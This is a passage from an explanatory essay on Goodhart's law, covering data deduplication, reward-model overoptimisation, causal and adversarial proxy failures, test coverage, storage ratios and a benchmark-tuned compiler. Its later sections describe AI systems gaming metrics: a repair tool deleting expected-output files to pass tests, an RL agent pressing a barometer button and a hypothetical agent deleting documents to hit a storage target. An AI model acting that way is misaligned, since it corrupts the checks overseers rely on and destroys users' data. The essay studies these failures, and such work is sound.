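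Suppose, for illustration, that good pages appear in ten snapshots each, junk pages appear in only one, and junk makes up 5% of the text. Removing all the duplicates cuts the good text to a tenth of its size and leaves the junk unchanged, so junk now makes up 34%. In two old snapshots from the real data, deduplicating documents raised the share of characters in repeated lines from about 0.5% to 1%, so the remaining documents were more repetitive internally.

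This looks like a change of regime, in which deduplication first removes spam and boilerplate and later removes evidence that a page was worth keeping. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of near-identical pages, and that the harm comes from removing clusters of fewer than about 100, which are mostly the same page from different snapshots. A count of duplicates does not distinguish between the two kinds of cluster. The cluster-size explanation is only a hypothesis, but the comparison of kept and removed text supports it.

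Hugging Face suggests that the effect may shrink as filters improve, because better filters would catch the junk before deduplication could concentrate it. A later check on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier had rated as educational, fits this. In *Most of the data is duplicated?*, a user called underspirit found that only 25% of its documents remained after removing exact copies. A member of the Hugging Face team replied that MinHash deduplication across snapshots would leave about 200 billion tokens, and that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens did equally well with or without this step.

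Another user in the same discussion pointed out that this test is weaker than it sounds, because a model trained on 350 billion tokens from a set of 200 billion must be trained on many of them more than once. About 43% of its training tokens are repeats. If every document had the same number of copies, the figure without deduplication would be about 50%, which is not much higher. Real copies are less evenly spread, so the true difference is larger, but a null result here doesn't establish that deduplication across snapshots is harmless.

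The effect of duplicates also depends on how much of the data a model is trained on. Penedo and colleagues simulated 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeats, but in a sample of 1 trillion, most documents appeared several times. A dataset that looks fine in a small test may therefore be too repetitive for a long training run.

Later work has complicated this picture but not overturned it. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the project to many other languages, deduplicates each language across all its snapshots. Models generally improved, but the gains varied widely between languages, and the amount of text available in a language didn't explain the variation. Repeating some documents according to how many copies had existed, a step called "rehydration", helped even where deduplication had not. *LLM360 K2* (2025) recommends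 keeping these counts because developers need them to decide how much weight a document deserves. Many sites may repost an article because it is good, but boilerplate appears millions of times regardless of its quality. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) also records the counts as one of several signs of quality. It warns against excessive deduplication, but bases the warning on earlier studies.

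Two papers from 2026 put more emphasis on the harm done by keeping duplicates. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, more capable models learn almost the same thing from two documents with the same meaning but different wording, so such pairs increasingly act like exact copies. Larger datasets also contain more of these pairs. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* measures the damage from exact repeats in a controlled setting. It criticises the closest earlier study for training every model on 300 billion tokens regardless of size, which gave the large models too little training and the small ones far too much. If these papers are right, the best amount of deduplication increases with model and dataset size, and the level that suited FineWeb's small test models may be too low for a frontier system.

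### Scanners that changed the numbers

In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox office machines were altering numbers in the documents they scanned, including by swapping sixes and eights. He describes what happened in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that a room marked 21.11 on one building plan came out as 14.13.

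The cause was a compression format called JBIG2, which saves space by a looser kind of deduplication. A page of text contains the same characters many times, so the software can store one image of each and reuse it:

1. Cut the page into small patches, such as individual characters.
2. Compare each patch with the ones already in a dictionary.
3. If the difference is small enough, store only a reference to the dictionary patch and its position on the page. Otherwise, add the new patch to the dictionary.

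JBIG2 merges patches that look alike, even if they aren't identical, as Kriesel explains in a passage quoted in *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents*. If the dictionary holds a 6 and the next patch is a slightly blurred 8, the software may print the 6 again. Exact deduplication can't change a document in this way, because it only merges identical data.

The method assumes that two patches with few differing dots show the same character, which is reasonable for large, clear type. But an 8-point digit is only about 23 dots tall at 300 dots per inch, and about 16 at 200. At that size, the short stroke that distinguishes an 8 from a 6 covers only a few dots, and specks and ragged edges can make two printed 6s differ by as much. The number of differing dots is then no longer a good guide to whether the characters are the same.

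Readers who see a blurred digit at least know to check the original, but a substituted digit can look perfectly sharp, so the scan may seem more legible than it is. A quality proxy based on sharpness would not detect the error either.

Xerox first played the problem down. A correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* reports Xerox's position that the fault affected scanning but not photocopying, and appeared only if users changed both the compression and image quality settings. Xerox also promised a software patch. In a second statement, a vice president assured customers that character substitution would not occur at the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at those settings, and Xerox did too when it followed his instructions, according to Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring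 On Factory Settings*.

This case involved little optimisation pressure, since nobody searched thousands of compression methods for the smallest files. A lower tolerance for differences might have avoided the problem. The case is still a good warning for the archive's designer. Once exact duplicates run out, merging near-duplicates is an obvious next way to save space, and the errors it causes can be undetectable from either the file size or the appearance of the page.

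### Over-optimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured for language models at OpenAI what neither of these cases shows: how the goal changes as optimisation pressure increases step by step.

Human judgements are too expensive for an experiment of this kind, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the "gold" model, in place of human judges. Its score served as G. They used about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

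In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

G = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline, and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve starts at 0, peaks at d = a/2b with a height of a²/4b, and returns to 0 at d = a/b.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or an N between 147 and 148:

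| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. Ten draws achieve 83% of the possible gain, and using 1,000 draws instead of 148 loses only 5% of it, although it takes nearly seven times as much computing. A more accurate proxy allows much more searching. Halving b doubles the height of the peak but moves it to d = 4, which takes 24 million draws to reach.

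Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, and it fitted the new results. This is much better evidence for the formula than a fit to data they already had.

For reinforcement learning, the best formula was d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

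Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and were less prone to over-optimisation. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

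Gao and colleagues interpret the formula using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. They link a to regressional Goodhart, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the downturn, which b represents, mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more does not help. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

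That is plausible but indirect. They reason, much as Kwa and colleagues did later, that the gold score couldn't have fallen if the proxy's errors were independent of the goal and either normally distributed or tightly bounded. They acknowledge that the errors could have had a different distribution, though Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. A more convincing case would identify the features that the proxy scored too highly in the winning answers and show that they lay outside its training data.

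The downturn also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The paper uses GPT-4 to judge how often the model's answers beat human-written ones. The formula from reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because correcting for it didn't remove the downturn and may have made it worse.

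Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pD)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, D is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

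The two limits have separate causes. A small K keeps the model close to its baseline, however good the data are. A small D limits what can be learned, because D comparisons cover at most 2D responses and provide no information about the rest. The best possible choice is therefore no better than the best of about 2pD random draws. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With p = 1, raising D from 600 to 300,000 raises this upper limit by only 37%.

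Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log D) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve in log D explained 99.0%, and a straight line in D explained 57%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two curves. The square-root curve fit significantly better than the log D curve for the larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, the log D curve fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

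These results support the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the gain grows roughly with d. They also show that the height of the peak depends on the data, but they don't explain the fall after it. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' mathematical construction is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Its scores are therefore right on average for whatever answers are selected, and further optimisation can't lower the expected true score. A trained reward model has no such guarantee when it scores answers unlike any it has seen. Both studies also use another model as the judge, so neither measures when people would begin to prefer the less optimised answers.

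## Causal Goodhart: changing the metric without changing the goal

Suppose that in the hypothetical archive's baseline, some collections have a careful curator and others don't. Careful curators remove duplicates, and they also write clear titles and file documents where readers will look. Collections with few duplicates are therefore easy to search, even if the duplicates themselves hardly bother anyone. A script that deletes every duplicate gives a neglected collection the same low count, but it doesn't improve the titles or filing, so readers search for as long as before.

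In causal Goodhart, the designer acts to raise the metric in a way that bypasses whatever made the metric track the goal. By Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal Goodhart if it disappears when the designer only picks options that already score high on the metric and does nothing to raise their scores.

### One score, three histories

Let C be the curator's care, M the score for being free of duplicates, and G usability, with

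M = C + e and G = C + f

where C, e and f are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and follow normal curves. The covariance of M and G is 1 and the variance of M is 2, so among collections as people keep them, the average goal value is half the score. But the goal value of a collection that scores 4 depends on how it got there:

| How the collection came to score 4 | Average goal value |
| --- | --- |
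| The designer found it among existing collections | 2 |
| A script deleted duplicates from a collection picked at random | 0 |
| A curator with C = 4 took over (4 is then the average score) | 4 |

The first row shows only the regressional effect, because half of a high score is luck. The script's result is worse by 2, which is the causal effect. The new curator does better than the correlation predicts, because luck adds nothing to the score on average.

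If the existing collections that score 4 also had an average goal value of 0, the script would not be the cause, and the designer should suspect extremal Goodhart. Checking this requires collections that reached such a score without the script, and in this model only about one in 430 scores 4 or more.

The script is usually more useful than the table suggests, because duplicates themselves do some harm. Suppose each point of M adds 0.2 to usability directly, so that G = C + 0.2M + f. Existing collections that score 4 on M then average 2.8 on G, while a random collection that the script raises to 4 averages 0.8. The script helps readers, but less than a third as much as one would expect from the correlation.

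### Where the designer intervenes

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal Goodhart by the point at which the regulator intervenes.

In the first case, the regulator acts on a *shared cause* of metric and goal. For the archive, that means giving every collection an equally excellent curator. Both M and G rise, so readers are much better off. But the correlation between M and G falls from 0.5 to 0, because the collections now differ only in e and f, which are unrelated. The collection with the fewest duplicates now has that position by luck, so studying it won't show a designer what makes a collection usable. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking generally. Scores on two different tests will then probably correlate less than before, although the pupils need not be worse off.

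The second kind involves an *intermediary* between goal and metric. Suppose readers who can't find a document upload their own copy. Poor usability then causes extra uploads, which create duplicates, so a low duplicate count is evidence that readers are finding things. If the designer makes the software reject any file the archive already holds, the duplicates stop, but readers still can't find the document and the designer has lost the main sign of the problem.

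The third kind is *metric manipulation*, in which the regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. The archive's software could do this by leaving one server out of the duplicate count. The script that deletes duplicates also belongs here, even though the curator is a shared cause of the low count and the easy searching, because Manheim and Garrabrant classify by what the regulator changes. They point out that once somebody sets the metric directly, it doesn't matter how the goal was connected to it.

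In each of these simple models, the metric stops being informative, but the goal stays the same or improves. To harm the goal, the action must also affect it through a further path, as when the script deletes the travel policy's second entry. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a path like this for wind power, where a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building many in one area may change the wind enough to invalidate the model.

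A mistaken belief about causes does not produce causal Goodhart by itself. Suppose a designer believes that duplicates make searching slow, when careless curators cause both the duplicates and the slow searches. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, if the designer only selects among existing collections, the mistake can lead to regressional or extremal errors but not causal ones. For instance, if one curator looks after all the collections, the level of carelessness is the same for each, and choosing the one with the fewest duplicates does not make searching faster.

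In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that ignores the causal structure behind its data ends up with a proxy that departs from the goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each consists of a goal, a proxy, the variables the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. The curator is an ordinary confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together. The paper's emphasis on learning matters for automated systems because a model can learn the wrong structure in training, before anyone uses it to change anything.

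### A dog and a barometer

A learning system that acts on its surroundings could in principle learn from the results that manipulating a metric brings no benefit. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether two standard algorithms learn this in a deliberately simple problem.

A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. It gets a reward of 8 for walking in sunshine without its coat, 4 for walking in rain with the coat on, and −8 for wearing the coat in sunshine or going without it in rain. High air pressure makes the next period sunny 90% of the time, and low pressure makes it rainy 90% of the time. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it has a barometer that is right 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that makes the next reading high, whatever the pressure. At each step the dog can go out with or without the coat, wait, or press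 the button. Waiting and pressing each give a reward of −1.

In the first experiment, pressure is high or low with equal probability in every period. A genuine high reading then means an 82% chance of sun, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After a press the reading is always high and contains no information. The chance of sun is 50%, and going out without a coat earns 0. The dog should obviously go out without a coat when the reading is high to begin with. Its reward depends on what it does when the reading is low:

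| Response to a low reading | Expected reward | Average in Ashton's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for a high one | 4.12 | 4.15 |
| Go out in the coat | 3.48 | No run settled on this |
| Press the button, then go out without a coat | 2.06 | 2.05 |

Ashton trained two algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C learned to wait in every run, while DQN always learned to press the button, although it had five times as many practice episodes. When Ashton let the dog observe the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time.

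A system trained on rewards can learn to press, even though pressing is worse than simply putting the coat on, partly because of what it observes. The dog's input includes the current reading but not its own last action, so it cannot distinguish a reading it has produced from a genuine one. If high readings seem valuable, pressing will seem better than waiting, because pressing always leads to a high reading and waiting does so only half the time.

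That applies to both algorithms, but A2C didn't make this error. Ashton suggests that this is because they use experience differently. DQN stores past episodes and learns from random batches of them, so the good walks that followed genuine readings also raise its estimate for readings it produced. A2C learns only from episodes generated by its current strategy. Ashton was surprised by A2C's success and offers this explanation as a hypothesis.

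In a second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one period to the next 75% of the time. Pressing the button after a low reading now usually sent the dog out into the rain. DQN still learned to press it, in slightly different ways across the ten runs, and averaged 0.87, while A2C averaged 3.58.

The experiment used one toy problem with default settings, so it does not justify trusting A2C or avoiding DQN in general. Ashton proposes repeating it with a network that has memory, which could presumably learn to discount a reading that follows a press. The result does show that a system can act, receive the consequences, and still treat a reading it has manipulated as favourable evidence.

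### Coverage and the number of tests

Programmers use *test suites* to catch faults in software. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and usually check the result. Since nobody knows how many faults remain, many teams use *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, as a proxy.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five large Java programs. From the tests each program's developers had written, they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 suites. A tool then generated thousands of altered versions of each program, called *mutants*, each with one small change such as a reversed condition. A suite's score was the share of mutants it caught.

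They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which compares rankings. If τ is 0.8, then for two suites picked at random, the one with more coverage also catches more mutants about 90% of the time. If τ is 0, this falls to about 50%.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes pooled test suites of all sizes, the correlation (τ) between coverage and mutants caught ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 for the simplest type of coverage. But bigger suites cover more code and catch more mutants, so the researchers also compared suites of equal size. The correlation always fell. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type, so coverage was still a useful guide. For Joda Time, which handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. Stricter types of coverage did no better than the simple one.

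They also tried a second score that counts only the mutants in code the suite runs, which measures how thoroughly the tests examine that code. Among suites of the same size, its correlation with coverage was generally low. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was −0.35 even with all sizes pooled, meaning that suites that ran more of its code tended to examine that code less thoroughly.

Inozemtseva and Holmes write that a study of correlations can't support claims about the direction of causality, so they don't conclude that the number of tests drives both coverage and fault detection. They still advise against making coverage a target. Their evidence comes entirely from selection, because developers wrote all the tests for their own reasons and the researchers sampled from them. Somebody who has to reach 80% coverage by Friday can write tests that run the code and check only that it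 doesn't crash. The study contains no suites that people wrote under a coverage target, so it can't measure how much worse coverage becomes as an indicator of fault detection when they do.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, dispute that the number of tests is a confounder at all. Holmes is one of the co-authors. They make several objections to the method:

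- Coverage and size are so closely related that holding size fixed is bound to weaken the correlation with coverage, whatever causes what.
- Nobody writes a test suite by drawing a fixed number of tests at random, so the suites in such experiments are unrealistic.
- When the outcome is whether a suite catches one particular fault, the correlation can't reach 1. Even with a perfect relationship, it can't exceed about 0.8, or 0.58 if only a tenth of the suites catch the fault.

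The last objection is serious for some later studies, but it doesn't directly affect Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of thousands of mutants were caught. Chen and colleagues also point to a study of 250 Java projects, published at the same conference in 2014, in which coverage correlated strongly with mutants caught and adding suite size didn't improve the predictions.

Chen and colleagues set out three causal explanations that fit the data. The number of tests may drive both coverage and fault detection. Or pursuing coverage may lead developers to write more tests and so catch more faults. Or wanting effective tests may lead developers to write more tests, reach higher coverage and miss fewer faults. A coverage target should work well if the second explanation is true. If the third is true, as in the curator example, a target could raise coverage among developers who don't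 care about testing and achieve little else.

Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment, on 231 real faults. They built test suites by going through the developers' tests in random order and keeping each one that raised coverage. These suites caught more faults than random suites of the same size, so coverage is a decent guide for choosing among tests that people wrote in good faith.

Coverage is a poor guide to which tests to delete. When Chen and colleagues reduced test suites that had caught a fault to smaller sets with the same coverage, many no longer caught it. When they used mutants to reduce the suites instead, most still caught it. Two tests can run the same line and check different things about it, so a test that adds no coverage is not necessarily redundant in the way a second copy in the archive is.

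### Folders that looked like duplicates

In October 2018, Microsoft released a Windows update with code to remove duplicate folders, and some users lost their files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) describes the sequence of events.

Windows keeps standard folders such as Documents and Pictures in a default location, but users can redirect them, for example to a second drive when the first is full. After an April 2018 update, users who had done this complained of an extra, empty copy of these folders, so Microsoft added code to the October update to remove the "empty, duplicate known folders". Combined with a change to how the update was put together, this code deleted the original folders and their contents.

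Some of the original folders weren't empty, and Microsoft identified three ways in which this had come about:

1. A user redirected a folder to another drive but left some files in the old one.
2. A user redirected a folder to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, and the files stayed where they were when Windows offered to move them.
3. An early version of the OneDrive software redirected the folder itself when the user turned on automatic saving, and didn't move the existing files.

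In the third case, users had done nothing unusual. They had accepted a feature that saved their files automatically, and the update deleted the files that the feature had left behind.

Microsoft stopped the release after two days. It said users had reported actual data loss in one in 10,000 installations. A fault that rare is hard to catch by testing. A trial on 1,000 ordinary computers would have about a 10% chance of encountering it, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 computers.

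Yet volunteers who tested the update early had encountered the bug. According to Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update*, they reported that their files had been deleted, but Microsoft attributed their reports to a different bug with the same symptoms. Microsoft later let testers state how severe a problem was so that it could identify serious ones even when few people reported them. It re-released the update on 13 November 2018, the same day it published *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem*.

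The update fits Garrabrant's test well. A computer with no leftover folders is normally in good order, because its owner either never redirected anything or moved the files properly. Picking out such computers would have harmed nobody. The update instead made other computers look the same by deleting their leftover folders, which in some cases held the only copy of the files.

Microsoft's error is a marginal case of Goodhart's law. The company was responding to a complaint, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone was trying to minimise the number of folders. Without a metric being optimised, this is an ordinary software error with the causal structure of a Goodhart effect. The archive's script would make the same error because every folder it removed would raise its score.

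### Agents that act on files and code

When Garrabrant first proposed the four variants, he wrote that he couldn't think of a good AI example of the causal one. He thought most AI systems did not act in settings where it could arise, and those that did could easily avoid it. Much of machine learning at the time involved no such settings. If a developer chooses among ten trained models by their test scores, the choice doesn't change how any of them performs, so only the other variants can cause trouble.

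In Ashton's dog example, a widely used algorithm made the error in every run where the pressure was hidden, which is evidence against the claim that the error is easy to avoid. But Ashton also wrote in 2020 that, as far as Ashton knew, AI researchers had not explicitly identified causal Goodhart effects among their failure cases. Ashton offers one possible example, an agent that learned its own internal model of the computer game Doom and sometimes found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the game. This could just as well be extremal Goodhart, if those strategies led to situations in which the model had never been accurate.

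Ashton classifies most of the known failures, including those in a collection by Lehman, Clune and Misevic, as "shared cause", arguing that the AI learned to maximise the metric instead of the programmer's goal. This uses the term loosely, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a shared-cause intervention as one that acts on something that drives both the metric and the goal. In their terms, an AI that acts on its own score is manipulating the metric.

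Automated program repair illustrates this distinction. A repair tool might make random changes to a faulty program and keep the versions that pass the most tests, where each test compares the program's output with a file that holds the correct output. If a person wrote the program, matching every file almost certainly means that it works. But if the comparison treats a missing file as an empty one, a version that deletes the files and prints nothing will pass every test, and the tool will keep it. The program is at least as broken as before, and its perfect score comes entirely from deleting the files.

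Agents that manage files can manipulate a metric in the same way, but a deleted document doesn't prove that one has. Suppose the archive's designer asks an AI agent to free 200 GB, and readers later find documents missing. The agent may have misread which folder the designer meant, an error it could have made just as easily if the task had been to rename files. Or it may have deleted the documents because they were large and deleting them helped it reach 200 GB.

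Repeating the task on copies of the archive with different storage targets would help show whether an agent deletes documents to reach the target or because it misreads folder names. If the servers hold 120 GB of temporary files, an agent trying to reach the target can free 50 GB without deleting any documents. To free 200 GB, it would also have to delete 80 GB of documents, or 40,000 files at 2 MB each. An agent that misreads folder names would delete documents at either target. If losses jump only once the temporary files run out, that is also a change of regime, so the failure would be both causal and extremal Goodhart.

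By this standard, the email agent in Wang and colleagues' compaction experiment was not pursuing a metric, because it was not scored on how empty the mailbox was.

Agents with access to files and code remove Garrabrant's first reason for doubt, because they work in the kind of environment he thought most AI systems lacked. Whether a particular failure is the example he was missing depends on what number, if any, the agent was trying to raise, and a report of lost files may well leave that out.

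## Adversarial Goodhart: other parties exploit the metric

In adversarial Goodhart, someone other than the regulator exploits the metric for their own ends. The contractors who bid to run the hypothetical archive and the departments that fill it have a stake in it, unlike a script that deletes duplicates. Manheim and Garrabrant separate these cases by whether the regulator pays the other party according to the metric.

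### Shortlists and bounties

Suppose the archive's owner asks a contractor to submit layouts and will choose the one with the largest storage savings. The contractor earns the same fee whichever layout wins, but some layouts will need more paid maintenance later. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *adversarial misalignment*. The other party makes a selection first, knowing how the regulator will select afterwards. They consider it the closest of their cases to Campbell's law, and give it a simple model:

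M = G + X and M_A = G_A × X

G_A is the maintenance fees the contractor wants, and M_A is the number the contractor uses to select layouts. As before, X is the part of the savings that doesn't help readers. Let X and G_A each be 1 or −1, independently, and let M_A be 1 when they are equal. The contractor submits a shortlist containing only layouts with M_A = 1. The shortlist looks fair because its maintenance fees are average. But an owner who chooses by savings will favour layouts with X = 1, and every such layout on the shortlist also has G_A = 1.

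With normal distributions, the effect is partial. If G, X and G_A are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between M_A and G_A is zero across all layouts, but about 0.85 among the tenth of layouts with the largest savings. (The correlation across all layouts is zero only if X has mean 0, although Manheim and Garrabrant state that it is zero for a normal X with any mean.) Selecting by M_A also favours layouts with large errors in either direction, which makes the savings a worse guide to usability.

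A *cobra effect* starts when the regulator rewards a higher metric, so that the other party wants G_A + M instead of G_A alone. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the situation "supposed", so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

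In their terms, the breeders found a cause of the metric that the authorities had overlooked because it had never varied. Nobody had farmed cobras before it was profitable. The archive would have the same problem if its owner paid departments, say, 10 cents for every duplicate they deleted. A department could copy a folder of 5,000 files, delete the copies and collect $500.

The paid party can also earn its reward just by selecting what gets measured, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a *non-causal* cobra effect. If the owner paid departments for their average savings, a department could raise its average by withholding documents that compress badly, such as photographs. The department would not have altered any files, but readers would be unable to find the photographs.

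Adversarial Goodhart differs from causal Goodhart in that someone other than the person who sets the targets acts on the metric. For example, if a head teacher sets the targets and pays teachers by their pupils' grades, a teacher who changes those grades causes a cobra effect.

### What storage vendors count

Storage vendors decide what goes into the data-reduction ratios they report, and buyers use those ratios to compare vendors.

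Suppose 100 TB of data takes up 50 TB of disk, a ratio of 2:1. The owner then takes nine *snapshots*, which record the data at a particular moment. A new snapshot shares every block of storage with the original, so it takes up almost no space. If the software counts each snapshot as a full copy, it reports 1,000 TB on the same 50 TB of disk, and the ratio rises to 20:1 even though the system saves no more space than before.

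NetApp's *How to interpret storage efficiency ratios in OnCommand System Manager* gives such a rule for its ONTAP 9.0 software. The overall ratio divides the space that active files, snapshots and clones appear to use by the physical space they occupy. NetApp also lists the savings from deduplication and compression separately, so a customer who knows where to find those figures can leave the snapshots out.

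HPE's *Capacity efficiency metrics* describes a more generous count for its 3PAR systems. HPE's compaction ratio divides the *virtual size* of a volume and its snapshots by the physical space they use. Virtual size is the provisioned capacity, whether or not anyone has written data to it. In HPE's example, a 10 GiB volume that uses 2.5 GiB of disk has a ratio of 4:1, but the volume could have that ratio just because three-quarters of it is empty. HPE's separate deduplication ratio uses the amount of data written.

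If the 100 TB sits in a volume with a promised size of 500 TB, the choice of rule changes the ratio fiftyfold:

| What the ratio counts | Amount counted | Disk space | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data written | 100 TB | 50 TB | 2:1 |
| Data written, plus nine snapshots | 1,000 TB | 50 TB | 20:1 |
| Promised size | 500 TB | 50 TB | 10:1 |
| Promised size, plus nine snapshots | 5,000 TB | 50 TB | 100:1 |

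Both companies publish their rules. Counting snapshots is defensible for a customer who would otherwise have kept nine full copies, but it misleads a customer who wants to know how many disks next year's documents will need.

Vendors can use the counting rule to sell storage with a guarantee that is easy to meet. In *Sizing infrastructure based on vendor Data Reduction assumptions*, Odgers criticises a vendor that promised 10:1 on condition that customers back up every virtual machine at least once a day and keep the backups for 30 days. The "backups" are snapshots on the same system, so a 1 TB virtual machine counts as 31 TB after a month, and the software reports 31:1 without deduplicating or compressing anything. The guarantee would hold even if each backup contained 7% new data, because the 31 TB would then occupy 3.1 TB.

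Odgers withholds the vendor's name, and some critics of these ratios work for competitors, so the choice of target may be self-interested. Anyone can check the arithmetic, though. A buyer who ranks vendors by such a ratio gives them a financial incentive to count snapshots.

### A compiler tuned to a benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium, maintains benchmarks that manufacturers use to advertise processors. In early 2024, SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 results for Intel's Xeon chips, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. An early report, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*, gave a lower number.

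A *compiler* translates source code into instructions for the processor. One of the tests, xalancbmk, converts XML documents into formats such as HTML. SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler sped up this test "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", in a way that would help few other programs. SPEC left the old results online for reference and refused to publish new ones that used the optimisation.

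TechRadar cites an estimate by Phoronix that the optimisation could add about 4% to the overall "rate" score, which comes from running many copies of each test at once, and 9% to the "speed" score. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so if xalancbmk alone produced these gains, it must have run about 1.48 times as fast in the rate version (1.04^10) and 2.4 times as fast in the speed version (1.09^10).

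One of the flagged results, for an xFusion server, has an overall rate score of 282 and a xalancbmk score of 449 (SPEC, 2023). Phoronix estimates that the scores would have been about 271 and 303 without the optimisation. xFusion ran the test with Intel's compiler, and SPEC's ruling concerns the compiler, so it doesn't imply that xFusion knew about the optimisation.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a flagged HPE server with a newer Dell one. Both have two 60-core Intel processors with nearly identical cores, but the Dell's processors run at higher clock speeds, and Dell used a later compiler without the optimisation. The Dell was faster in nine of the ten tests and markedly slower in xalancbmk. This is only one pair of machines, but the missing optimisation probably explains why the Dell was slower in that test alone.

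Intel told TechRadar that it respected SPEC's decision and was concentrating on its customers' real workloads. It did not dispute the finding or explain the optimisation. A ServeTheHome reader, who admitted to guessing, suggested that because xalancbmk is a real program, similar code may exist elsewhere, and the optimisation might also have helped that code. Intel had removed the optimisation from its compiler before SPEC added the warnings.

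SPEC has since replaced the benchmark. SPEC (2026) announced a new collection in May with 52 tests, up from 43. SPEC's rules for it ban any "benchmark special", meaning a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC test that it doesn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. They set out how to identify one:

1. A method is a special if it recognises a SPEC test by name, contains parts of the test's code, or depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC test.
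2. A method is not a special if it speeds up at least one independent, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it.
3. If a method meets both conditions or neither, SPEC weighs less exact indicators, such as whether the method would plausibly work in a real program.

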